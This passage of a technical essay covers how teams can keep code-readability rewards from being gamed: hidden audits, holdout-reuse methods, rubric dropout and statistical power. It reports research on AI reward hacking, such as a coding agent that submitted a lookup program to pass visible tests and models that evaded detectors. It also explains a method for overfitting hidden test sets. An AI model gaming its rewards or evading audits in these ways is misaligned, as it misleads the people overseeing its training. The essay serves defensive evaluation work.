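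A judge that passes these tests can help the team choose which pairs people review. For example, the team could send reviewers the pairs where the judge disagrees with the readability score, plus a random sample of the rest to catch pairs where both are wrong. The main statistic should come from the random sample, since the disputed pairs aren't typical. If the readability score comes from a language model, a second model may share its bias toward comments and tidy formatting, so their agreement would be weak evidence of whether people understand the code.

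## Keeping some quality measures undisclosed

Readers are too slow to check every version of a generator's code, so a team may also want measures that the generator can't learn to satisfy. The team can use some measures to reward the generator, rank its answers or give it feedback, and keep others undisclosed and use them only to audit the finished code. The audit can include questions for readers as well as automated measures, as long as it works differently from the rewarded score.

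### Hiding the instrument but not the goal

The split needs rules about access. The people who tune the generator can see the goal, the rewarded score and all the code. A separate group of auditors writes the hidden items, applies them to a frozen sample and has no part in tuning. The tuning team learns only the results that both groups agreed beforehand to share, such as whether the code passed. The files containing the hidden items also need protection, because a coding agent may be able to read anything stored alongside the code. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, kept its hidden tests out of the agent's directory until the agent had finished.

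A team can disclose the purpose of an audit without revealing its contents. For the shipping function, it could publish the goal that a developer new to the code should be able to work out any customer's fee, and change the rule, within a few minutes. It would keep private the particular orders and changes that the auditors ask about. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) gives the example of an exam, where students know the subject but not the questions.

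Hidden items must stay within the published goal, or they will fail good code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal, 2026) looked for this fault in two benchmarks that test coding agents on real software issues. Two language models judged whether the tests enforced details the task never stated, and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. When Aggarwal relaxed the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 previously failed solutions passed. A readability audit would make the same mistake if it failed code for having long functions when the published goal covered only working out fees and changing the rule.

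### The case for secrecy and its costs

Manheim's main argument for secrecy is that people can't game a metric they don't know, and if they understand the goal, they will work towards whatever they expect the metric to reward. Secrecy works best when the designers have found weaknesses in the metric that they can't easily remove, and when participants are unlikely to guess the metric. It can also help when the aim is to measure rather than motivate, as in an audit.

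Manheim reasons from examples about people and institutions, but a generator in training differs from a student because reinforcement learning responds only to the reward. A hidden measure therefore gives the generator no incentive, and can influence only the developers who tune the generator.

Most of the disadvantages of secrecy also fall on those developers. Fast feedback helps people learn what others expect of them, and Manheim warns that too little transparency can make a system seem unfair and reduce trust. Developers who hear only that their generator failed don't know what to fix and may not believe the result. Publishing the goal helps in part, because developers can write their own questions about it and look for the problem. Auditors can also release retired items. They could name the general area of a failure, such as following a value through several functions, but each detail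 makes the next check easier to anticipate.

Secrecy also gives the auditors power that nobody else can easily check. Manheim points out that the people running a secret metric may cheat if they are themselves evaluated on the results. Auditors therefore shouldn't report to a manager whose success depends on the generator passing.

### What hidden measures catch and miss

The evidence on hidden measures comes from software tests and from rubrics for written answers, not from generators trained for readability.

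*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run an average of 59 visible tests per task, each covering a single feature. Another 93 tests were hidden and combined these features as a real user would. In a database task, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test could require both in one query. The specification called for every combination, and a reference solution passed both sets.

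The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though the relationship was loose (R² = 0.21).

One agent first wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line program that looked up the expected output for each visible test. The lookup program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure, which used only the visible score, selected the lookup program.

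Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad for a check on gaming. A gap alone is weak evidence of gaming because combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an honest agent with limited ability will also leave one. When they reviewed the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that the most common failure was features that worked alone but not together. Adding combined tests to the visible set shrank the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler.

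Hidden tests were less useful in the experiment by Gabor and colleagues. They gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven involved cheating and three used incomplete shortcuts, but the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

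A GPT-5 judge that read each problem and solution did better. On problems with clear specifications, it caught every known case of cheating and raised one false alarm, so the hidden tests added little. But there were only 12 known cases, and the researchers didn't review most of the solutions that no method had flagged. They also note that judges have done worse on larger codebases.

Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every visible and hidden test without solving the general problem. Both sets of tests came from the same pool, which lacked the inputs that would have exposed the shortcuts.

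Hiding a measure doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the visible one, because the same change will inflate both scores. Suppose auditors hide half of a set of questions that readers can answer from the comments alone. A generator rewarded for the visible half could learn to write comments that answer this kind of question, and it would do just as well on the hidden half.

The blind spot may lie in the judge or in the criteria it applies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of weighted criteria. Three stronger models then checked the same answers against the same criteria, so any disagreement had to come from the judges.

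At regular checkpoints, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the model's newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions, but with a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the criteria. The three reference judges preferred the resulting model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. During training, the answers became longer and contained more false claims.

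The reference judges were language models and the subject wasn't code, but comment density also rewards the presence of comments, whether or not they are useful. If a rubric asks for useful comments, a better judge could reject those that only restate a line of code. But even a perfect judge would accept Version B's padding if the rubric has no item on needless length. An audit therefore needs different criteria as well as a different judge, which is one reason Kadam's use of several instruments was valuable.

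Before relying on a hidden measure, auditors can check whether it has the same blind spots as the rewarded score. They could take twenty functions, write a padded version of each in the style of Version B, and confirm that readers find the padded versions no easier to understand. If the padded versions still score better than the originals on both measures, the hidden measure can't detect this kind of gaming. Manheim recommends a similar exercise, called pre-gaming, in which designers imagine how people could exploit a metric, though it finds only the tricks they think of.

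### How secrecy wears out

An audit can lose its value even if nobody leaks the questions. Suppose a team changes the generator's prompt after every check and keeps the change only if the hidden result improves. Some of the improvements will be luck with those particular items and won't carry over to other code. After enough rounds, the team will have tuned the generator to the audit without seeing its questions. Manheim also expects people to work out a secret metric from the rewards they receive, and considers secrecy more useful when designers change the metric after one use.

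How fast this wear happens depends on the number of hidden items, n, and the number of times the team asks for a score, k. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the known rates for the largest error. It grows roughly like √(log k/n) if the team fixes all k versions in advance, but can grow like √(k/n) if each version can depend on earlier scores. For 400 items and four adaptive queries, √(4/400) is 0.1, or 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

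*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that reaches the faster rate. Suppose each hidden item has a yes-or-no answer. The attacker submits random answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. These sheets agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The final sheet scores well on the hidden items but would do no better than chance on new ones.

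A well-meaning developer is unlikely to do this, and real benchmarks have been harder to game than the worst case suggests. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images, the best attack that Feldman and colleagues tried inflated the score by about 3 points after 5,000 queries. They attribute part of this resilience to the large number of possible labels, which an audit with yes-or-no answers would lack.

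### Rationing what each check reveals

An auditor can slow the wear by revealing less after each check. Thresholdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, uses an open set of items with visible results and a hidden set from the same source. The auditor chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget, then handles each new version as follows:

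1. If no budget remains, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the version's average score on the open set and on the hidden set.
3. Add random noise to the threshold, and compare it with the difference between the two averages.
4. If the difference is no larger than the noisy threshold, report the open score, which the team already knows.
5. If the difference is larger, report the hidden score with some noise added, reduce the budget by one and redraw the threshold's noise.

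With a threshold of 4 points and little noise, if a version scores 82% on the open set and 80% on the hidden set, the team will receive a score of 82%. If it scores 90% and 78%, the team might receive 77%, and the budget will fall by one. The team therefore learns little about the hidden set unless the open-set results have stopped generalizing.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout in a simulation with random labels, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. After repeated use of an ordinary hidden set of 10,000 examples, the accuracy measured on it was more than 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to about 4 percentage points.

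The proof covers m versions and a budget of B. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score until the team has overfitted B times, provided that the hidden set has at least this order of size:

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The number of versions appears only inside logarithms, so a team could test a great many if few of them overfit. But the constants are so large that the full formulas require almost 900,000 items for four versions, a budget of one, a maximum error of 10 points and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their simulation used less demanding ones.

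Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, needs no open set. It tracks the lowest error rate so far. If a new version's error rate is more than a fixed step below the last published figure, the auditor publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the auditor repeats the old figure. With a step of 5 percentage points, four versions with error rates of 30%, 27%, 24% and 33% would produce published figures of 30%, 30%, 25% and 25%.

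With a suitable step size, the gap between the published figure and the lowest true error so far is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee a gap below the order of √(log k/n). For 400 hidden items, these rates are (log(400k)/400)^(1/3) and √(log k/400), ignoring constant factors.

| Queries (k) | Versions fixed in advance | Adaptive, with exact scores | Adaptive, with the Ladder |
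|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The columns can't be compared exactly because the constants are missing, but the pattern suggests that the Ladder's guarantee becomes valuable only after dozens of queries. A more serious drawback for detecting gaming is that the Ladder never reports a decline. In the example, the fourth version is the worst, yet the published figure stays at 25%. This suits a competition, where only each team's best entry counts. An auditor who uses the Ladder for routine feedback needs a separate way to flag drops in comprehension.

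Another result from Dwork and colleagues may be more useful for a small audit. If everything the team has learned from the hidden set fits into b bits, the chance of a misleading next result grows by a factor of at most 2^b. With 400 independent items, a standard bound puts the chance that a score is off by 10 points or more at no more than 0.07%. Each pass-or-fail result is one bit, so after four of them the chance for the fifth check is at most 16 times as high, or about 1.1%. An auditor who reveals nothing else can therefore use the same set several times.

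### Where readers and code break the assumptions

All these figures assume that the hidden items are drawn independently from a source that doesn't change. Four hundred answers from 20 readers about 40 functions aren't independent, because answers from the same reader or about the same function tend to be right or wrong together. They may carry no more information than a much smaller number of independent answers. The source changes when developers start asking the generator for different kinds of code.

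The theorems also allow an auditor to test every version on the same items. An auditor can do this with a hidden analyzer by rerunning it on the code for a fixed set of prompts. But comprehension tasks need new readers or new functions for each check, and the differences between them add noise that the theorems don't account for.

The guarantees also fail if information leaks by another route, which the auditor's mathematics can't correct for. For example, readers may discuss the questions with developers, or the hidden prompts may end up in a model's training data.

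Thresholdout works only if the open and hidden items measure the same thing. A team could use it with two random sets of comprehension questions, but not with a readability score as the open measure and comprehension as the hidden one, because those could differ even without overfitting. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only ensure that the hidden score holds for new items of the same kind, so it wouldn't correct for anything that both sets fail to measure.

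### After a failed check

If a second sample confirms the failure, the team can roll the generator back to the last version that passed. This quickly protects the people who maintain the code, but the generator will probably learn the same trick again if it is trained further on the same score. Retiring the score removes the incentive but doesn't erase what the generator has learned, so hacking can return quickly if the team brings the old score back, as it did for Beigi and colleagues. Doing both addresses both problems but loses the training done since the last passing version.

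The team could instead continue training and either discard the answers that the audit flags or give them a low reward as a penalty. Suppose the generator writes four answers to a prompt. Two are clear and earn a reward of 0.6 each, and two are padded and earn 0.9 each. The audit catches only one of the padded answers, and the penalty cuts its reward to 0. GRPO reinforces or discourages each answer based on how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

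| Answer | No response | Flagged answer discarded | Flagged answer penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clear answer | −0.150 | −0.100 | +0.075 |
| Padded, flagged | +0.150 | Not used | −0.525 |
| Padded, missed | +0.150 | +0.200 | +0.375 |

The penalty has an advantage over discarding because it lifts the clear answers above the average instead of leaving them below it. But in both cases the padded answer that the audit missed scores highest, so training favors padding that the audit can't detect.

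Penalizing a flagged answer can also train the generator in cases where discarding it would not. If three answers are clear and earn the same reward and the fourth is flagged, discarding the fourth leaves no difference in reward to learn from, while penalizing it pushes the generator away from that answer. This helps if the generator responds by writing clearer code, but it may only learn to change whatever triggered the flag.

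No known experiment on readability has compared penalising flagged code with discarding it. Work on other kinds of reward hacking gives reason to be cautious about penalties, since models trained against a detector have sometimes reduced the behaviour it flagged while continuing to cheat in ways it missed. Discarding flagged code trains a model less directly to evade the detector, but it can still have that effect. Removing cheating examples before fine-tuning worked well for Khalifa and colleagues, but they could identify cheating exactly, which no readability audit can do.

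Any of these responses can turn the audit into a new target if its results keep shaping the generator. A single rollback uses one pass-or-fail result, but flags on 10,000 training answers can reveal up to 10,000 bits, too many for the bit-counting guarantee to be useful. Repeated rollbacks also reveal more information each time. A team that saves ten checkpoints and releases the one with the best hidden score is using best-of-n selection on the audit, which is then no longer held out. A team that wants to discard or penalize answers during training should use a separate detector and keep the audit's results out of training.

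## Rotating and randomizing the measures

An audit can detect gaming, but the generator still trains against the rewarded score. A team can make that score harder to game by changing the measures used to compute it. How much this helps depends on when the team changes the measures and whether the new ones have the same weaknesses as the old ones.

### When to change the measure

Some teams have a program pick the criteria at random from an existing pool at every training step, so meeting any one criterion isn't rewarded every time.

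Changing the measure at each release takes less preparation, but the measure then stays fixed between releases. In the coding experiments described earlier, models learned exploits within a few hundred steps, so a generator could game the current measure long before the next release. Bringing back an old measure is also risky, since Beigi and colleagues' model returned to hacking much faster the second time.

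A team can also replace a criterion only when someone finds that the generator is gaming it. This avoids discarding criteria that still work. But the generator has already learned to game the criterion by the time it is replaced, and the method fails if nobody notices the gaming.

### How uncertain rewards affect people

Uncertainty about rewards can discourage people from gaming them. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. The employer can't observe effort, only a noisy measure of performance on each task. One task is easier for the worker, and only the worker knows which.

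The worker's cost is ½(e + λh)², where e is effort on the easier task, h is effort on the harder one, and λ, which is at least 1, determines how much more the harder task costs. If both tasks pay the same known rate, the worker puts all the effort into the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would correct this, but the employer doesn't know which task is harder for the worker. Letting workers choose between contracts doesn't solve the problem, because a bonus for task 2 appeals most to people who find task 2 easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known linear contracts makes both kinds of worker put effort into both tasks.

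The employer can instead leave the pay rates to chance. Half the time, the contract pays β per unit of performance on task 1 and kβ on task 2, and otherwise it swaps the rates. The constant k lies between −1 and 1, and a lower k makes the rates more unequal. The worker has to choose how much effort to make before learning the result. Someone who works on only one task is gambling that it will be the well-paid one, and a risk-averse worker can reduce the gamble by doing some of both. When the worker puts effort into both tasks, the gap is

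e − h = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where r measures the worker's aversion to risk. Suppose the harder task costs 1.2 times as much (λ = 1.2), β is 1 and k is 0, so the employer pays only for the task that the draw selects.

| Risk aversion (r) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

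A worker who cares only about average pay ignores the harder task completely, just as under a known contract.

The lottery also costs the employer money. A risk-averse worker will accept uncertain pay only if it is higher on average, and basing pay mostly on one task makes pay more sensitive to errors in measuring that task. A known contract is better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to balance the tasks, or if balance matters little to the employer. Random rates work best when the two tasks are almost equally hard, the worker strongly dislikes risk, and the measurements are accurate or tend to err in the same direction.

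### Why a generator responds differently

Reinforcement learning normally pushes a generator towards a higher average reward, as in the row with no risk aversion. Suppose a program picks one of two readability metrics with equal probability at each step. A trick that adds 0.4 to one metric and subtracts 0.1 from the other still gains 0.15 on average, the same as if the reward were the average of the two metrics. The gain disappears only if the program picks the second metric at least 80% of the time, or if the trick lowers one metric at least as much as it raises the other.

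Rewarding the lower of the two scores works better against this trick. If an answer scores 0.5 on both metrics and the trick changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.4, the reward falls by 0.1. Ederer and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement, in which the employer chooses the pay rates after seeing the results. The more a worker concentrates on one task, the less likely the employer is to choose the higher rate for it, so workers have a reason to balance their effort besides their dislike of risk. But rewarding the lower score gives no credit for improving the higher one, and it can't stop a trick that raises both.

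The original model applies more directly to the developers who tune the generator. If they have a lot to lose by failing a release check and don't know which measures it will use, they have a reason to work on all of them. Ederer and colleagues also find that an employer with many tasks can save on monitoring by rewarding performance on a few chosen at random. A team could do the same with expensive checks, though using fewer checks makes the developers' results depend more on luck.

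### How Rubric Dropout works

Random selection might still help a generator that maximizes average reward, because it makes some strategies harder to learn. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested this with rubrics. At each training step, their method removes a random share f of the criteria from the reward, though it always keeps at least three. The reward for an answer is then

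R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

where, for each criterion k, mₖ is 1 if the method keeps it and 0 if not, wₖ is its weight, and sₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. The sums run over all the criteria, so R is the satisfied share of the weight that remains. If the method keeps three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that satisfies only the first two earns 5/6, or 0.83.

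Within a step, all the answers to a prompt share the same selection of criteria, called a mask. If each answer had its own mask, one could beat another by drawing easier criteria. A shared mask also gives every answer the same denominator, which cancels out when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so dropout needs no extra calls and the team can log the full score.

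Before that division, dropout only rescales the average signal. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. In general, the variance of the lead is f(1 − f) Σ aₖ², where aₖ is the answer's lead on criterion k, so the noise is greatest for answers that depend on one heavily weighted criterion. Since noise slows learning, dropout may slow the learning of narrow tricks more than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

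GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this because the standard deviation also depends on the mask. If the trick that adds 0.4 or subtracts 0.1 were the only difference between a group's answers, the division would remove the size of the change and leave only its direction, so the two metrics' effects would cancel out. But answers usually differ in other ways too. If half of them use the trick and the other differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the push is +0.71 under one metric and −0.24 under the other, so training still favors the trick.

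### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions with different rubrics. Grading every training answer with the stronger judge would have been expensive because it cost 20 times as much.

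Without dropout, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model's medical answers rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. For science answers, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The table shows the stronger judge's average score late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

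| Model size | Medical: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, dropping half of the criteria raised the score by 2.0 points in medicine (before rounding) and 7.0 in science. Eleven of the twelve dropout results beat training without dropout, and the other tied. But dropout only reduced the decline in scores. In science, the largest model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it.

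The medical gains are less certain because most results come from a single run. Two runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1. The second score is no better than the 23.2 without dropout, so chance could explain a gain of two or three points. The science gains for the largest model are more convincing, although nobody repeated those runs.

Higher dropout rates don't always help. In medicine, the largest model scored 28.7 with 20% dropout, 28.5 with 40%, and 27.7 with 60%, which was slightly worse than with no dropout. Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good, but this difference is also small enough to be chance.

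The training judge's scores would not have shown most of the benefit of dropout. At step 600, that judge accepted 89.5% of the criteria for the science answers without dropout and 88.3% with 50% dropout, while the stronger judge accepted 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it. The improvements were largest on criteria that required substance, such as comparing findings or explaining limitations. Without dropout, answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

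This padding resembles the comments in Version B of the shipping function, but the experiment involved no code. The "gold" standard was also a language model, so its errors could have changed as the answers changed. No readers tested whether the answers were easier to understand.

The peak scores were similar with and without dropout, at 31.5% and 31.2% for the largest medical model, so a team that stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout. Dropout mainly limits the damage when a team trains past the peak without knowing it.

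### Near-duplicate criteria

Dropping a criterion has little effect if another one rewards the same behavior. Suppose three criteria are identical and each is dropped independently 50% of the time. All three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), so the generator can still earn the reward in the other 87.5% of steps. Block Dropout, also by Yang and colleagues, groups such criteria and drops them together, so the shared reward disappears 50% of the time.

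The problem can be worse with a small pool. If a team has six measures and always drops three, there are 20 possible selections, and only one removes all three copies, so the shared reward would be absent just 5% of the time.

Yang and colleagues formed the groups by using a language model to compare the criteria's wording. In their largest science model, dropping about half of the criteria individually removed only about 20% of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria rewarded many of the same things. They estimated that dropping criteria in groups would remove about 30%.

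Block Dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than individual dropout in the six reported comparisons. The largest gain was on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where the comparison used the later of two runs for each method. In the earlier runs, individual dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1. The results favor Block Dropout overall, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Similar wording may be a poor basis for grouping code metrics. "Low cyclomatic complexity" and "short functions" are worded differently, but splitting a function improves both. A team could instead group metrics whose scores rise and fall together across answers to the same prompt.

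### Reweighting, ensembles and evolving rubrics

POW3R changes the weights of criteria instead of dropping some. It gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ, since these best separate better answers from worse ones. If a share p of answers satisfies a criterion, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when half of them do. A criterion that a trick satisfies would therefore get the most weight when the trick has spread to half of the answers, just as the generator is learning it.

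In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, POW3R scored 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. But the gap was small, and the POW3R score came from a single run of a modified version that lacked the original's smoothing over time and its balancing of criteria within categories. The result is a reason for caution about reweighting, but it doesn't show that reweighting fails in general.

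An ensemble combines scores from several reward models. It can help if the models make different mistakes, but the team has to train and run all of them. Yang and colleagues describe dropout as an implicit ensemble, since each selection of criteria acts as a slightly different reward without extra compute. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. How a team combines the scores also matters. The trick with the two metrics raises the combined score by 0.15 if the team averages them, but lowers it by 0.1 if the team takes the lower one.

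Dropout and ensembles draw on existing criteria, whereas evolving rubrics can add missing ones. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes rubrics for research questions that change during training as the model finds new evidence and develops new behaviors. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, the system keeps adding negative rules for reward hacking that it detects. Other methods that Mahmoud and colleagues review find new criteria by comparing pairs of answers. For a generator that writes redundant comments, the new rule might penalize any comment that only restates the next line of code. The generator could respond with comments that are worded differently but just as useless, so the team would have to keep looking for new forms of gaming.

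A team can also look for such gaps before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one language model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but does the task badly. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric until that answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria remain. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

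The resulting rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The gains were only about three points on the two code sets. None of these tests measured how well readers understood code, but the method could suit readability. The attacking model could try to write something like Version B before the generator does, which would automate the pre-gaming that Manheim recommends.

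### Rotating readability measures

Suppose a team rotates the five scores from the shipping example. Lower complexity and higher comment density count as better.

| Score | Version B against A | Version B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | Better (2 against 4) | Better (2 against 4) |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | Worse (7 against 4) | Worse (7 against 4) |
| Highest cognitive complexity | Better (1 against 6) | Better (1 against 3) |
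| Total cognitive complexity | Better (3 against 6) | Equal (3 against 3) |
| Comment density | Better (50% against 0%) | Better (50% against 29%) |

If the team draws three scores at random and favors the version that wins on more of them, B beats A in all ten possible draws. Against the clearer Version C, B wins seven draws and ties three. C never wins a draw because splitting functions or adding comments improves most of the scores, and rotation can't stop a trick that improves almost every measure in the pool.

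The team could change the result by adding a different kind of measure, such as the share of comments that restate the next line. Version B scores 100% on this measure and Version C scores 0%. If the team includes it in every draw and picks the other two measures at random, C wins four of the ten draws, B wins three, and three are ties. This is an improvement, but the team would still need to remove or group some of the overlapping measures. If it dropped the new measure half the time, like the others, the generator would often train with nothing to discourage redundant comments.

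Some parts of the reward should therefore stay fixed while others rotate. Correctness tests should stay, for example, because broken code shouldn't be rewarded whichever readability measures are in use. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar setup for training models to predict what a software environment will return. A fixed share of the reward comes from rules that check whether an answer is correct, so a biased judge can't affect that share.

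A team also needs to know which shared weaknesses the generator is likely to find first. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares how often a planted shortcut appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. The odds of a shortcut are the number of answers with it divided by the number without it. The odds ratio is the odds among successful answers divided by the odds among unsuccessful ones, so a value above 1 means the shortcut was more common in successful answers.

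On an instruction-following task, a shortcut with an odds ratio of 1.09 led to hacking at step 116, while shortcuts with ratios of 0.86 and 0.53 led to it at steps 301 and 478. The researchers suggest that training reinforces a shortcut along with the good answers in which it appears. They found the same relationship on a medical task, but only six runs in total led to hacking, so the evidence is limited.

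For readability, this suggests starting with features common in clear code, such as comments and short functions. Suppose 60% of the early answers that readers understand have dense comments, and 40% of those they don't, for an odds ratio of (0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6), or 2.25. A generator could start using more comments simply because they appear in clear code, then keep adding them after they stop helping. In that case, comment density would be a poor choice for most of the pool, however often the team rotates the rest.

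### Keeping scores comparable

Changing a measure makes progress harder to track. If one release scores 74 on the old measure and the next scores 78 on a new one, the code may be clearer, or the new measure may give the same code a higher score. A fixed set of functions, called anchor items, can help distinguish the two. The team scores these functions with every new measure and never uses them for training or tuning.

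Suppose the anchor functions average 70 on the old measure and 76 on the new one. From the first release to the second, the code's raw score rose by 4 points, but its lead over the anchors fell from 4 points to 2.

The comparison also needs to account for how widely each measure spreads the scores. If the anchors have a standard deviation of 10 on the old measure and 5 on the new one, a 2-point lead on the new measure corresponds to 4 points on the old. To convert a new score x to the old scale, the team can use

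old mean + (old standard deviation/new standard deviation) × (x − new mean)

with the means and standard deviations taken from the anchors. For the second release, this gives 70 + (10/5) × (78 − 76), or 74, the same score as the first. The apparent decline came from the scale. A few anchor functions give only a rough estimate of the spread, so a team needs enough of them to avoid mistaking a change of scale for a change in the code.

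The same approach works when the team changes its comprehension questions. It can ask the new type of question about the anchor functions, using readers who haven't seen them. If these readers find the new questions easier on unchanged code, the team should expect higher scores on the generator's latest code too.

The anchors should include padded pairs like those auditors can use to check a hidden measure for blind spots. If a new measure ranks the padded version higher, the team can reject the measure before it enters the reward. Ordinary code alone could show that the new measure is stricter or more generous than the old one, but not that it can be gamed in the same way.

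Even anchors eventually need replacing, because they may leak into a model's training data or stop resembling the team's code. The team should score old and new anchors together for at least one release before retiring the old set. Otherwise, it couldn't tell how the new anchors' scores relate to earlier ones.

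## Sample size, cost and the timing of checks

A comprehension check can raise a false alarm or miss a real decline. Collecting more answers makes misses rarer but takes more reader time, so a team has to decide how large a drop it needs to detect, and how soon. Any such plan has to rely partly on assumptions and partly on figures from experiments that studied other questions.

### How many answers a check needs

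The significance level is the probability of reporting a change when comprehension hasn't changed. In a two-sided test at the usual 5%, there is a 2.5% chance of reporting a false drop and a 2.5% chance of reporting a false rise. Power is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing one such change in five. The minimum detectable drop is the smallest drop that a check detects with that probability.

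These quantities depend on each other. As *Evolution of statistical analysis in empirical software engineering research* (2017) explains, fixing any three of sample size, effect size, significance level and power determines the fourth. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018) recommends deciding in advance on the smallest effect that would matter. If the share of correct answers falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of independent answers needed for each version is about

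(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this gives 7.84 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290 answers per version. A fall to 60% needs only about 79.

The formula assumes independent answers, but answers from the same reader tend to be right or wrong together. If each reader answers m questions and any two of those answers have a correlation of r, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many answers, a factor called the design effect. With 12 questions per reader and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.1.

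The table also assumes that each answer takes three minutes, including reading the code, and that different readers test the two versions.

| Correct answers fall from 80% to | Independent answers per version | Answers at 12 per reader | Readers per version | Reader hours, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79 | 166 | 14 | 17 |
| 70% | 290 | 609 | 51 | 61 |
| 75% | 1,091 | 2,291 | 191 | 229 |
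| 78% | 6,507 | 13,665 | 1,139 | 1,367 |

To detect a drop half as large, a check needs nearly four times as many answers. Few teams could afford enough answers to detect a two-point drop, so a small decline could continue through many checks without any of them giving a clear result.

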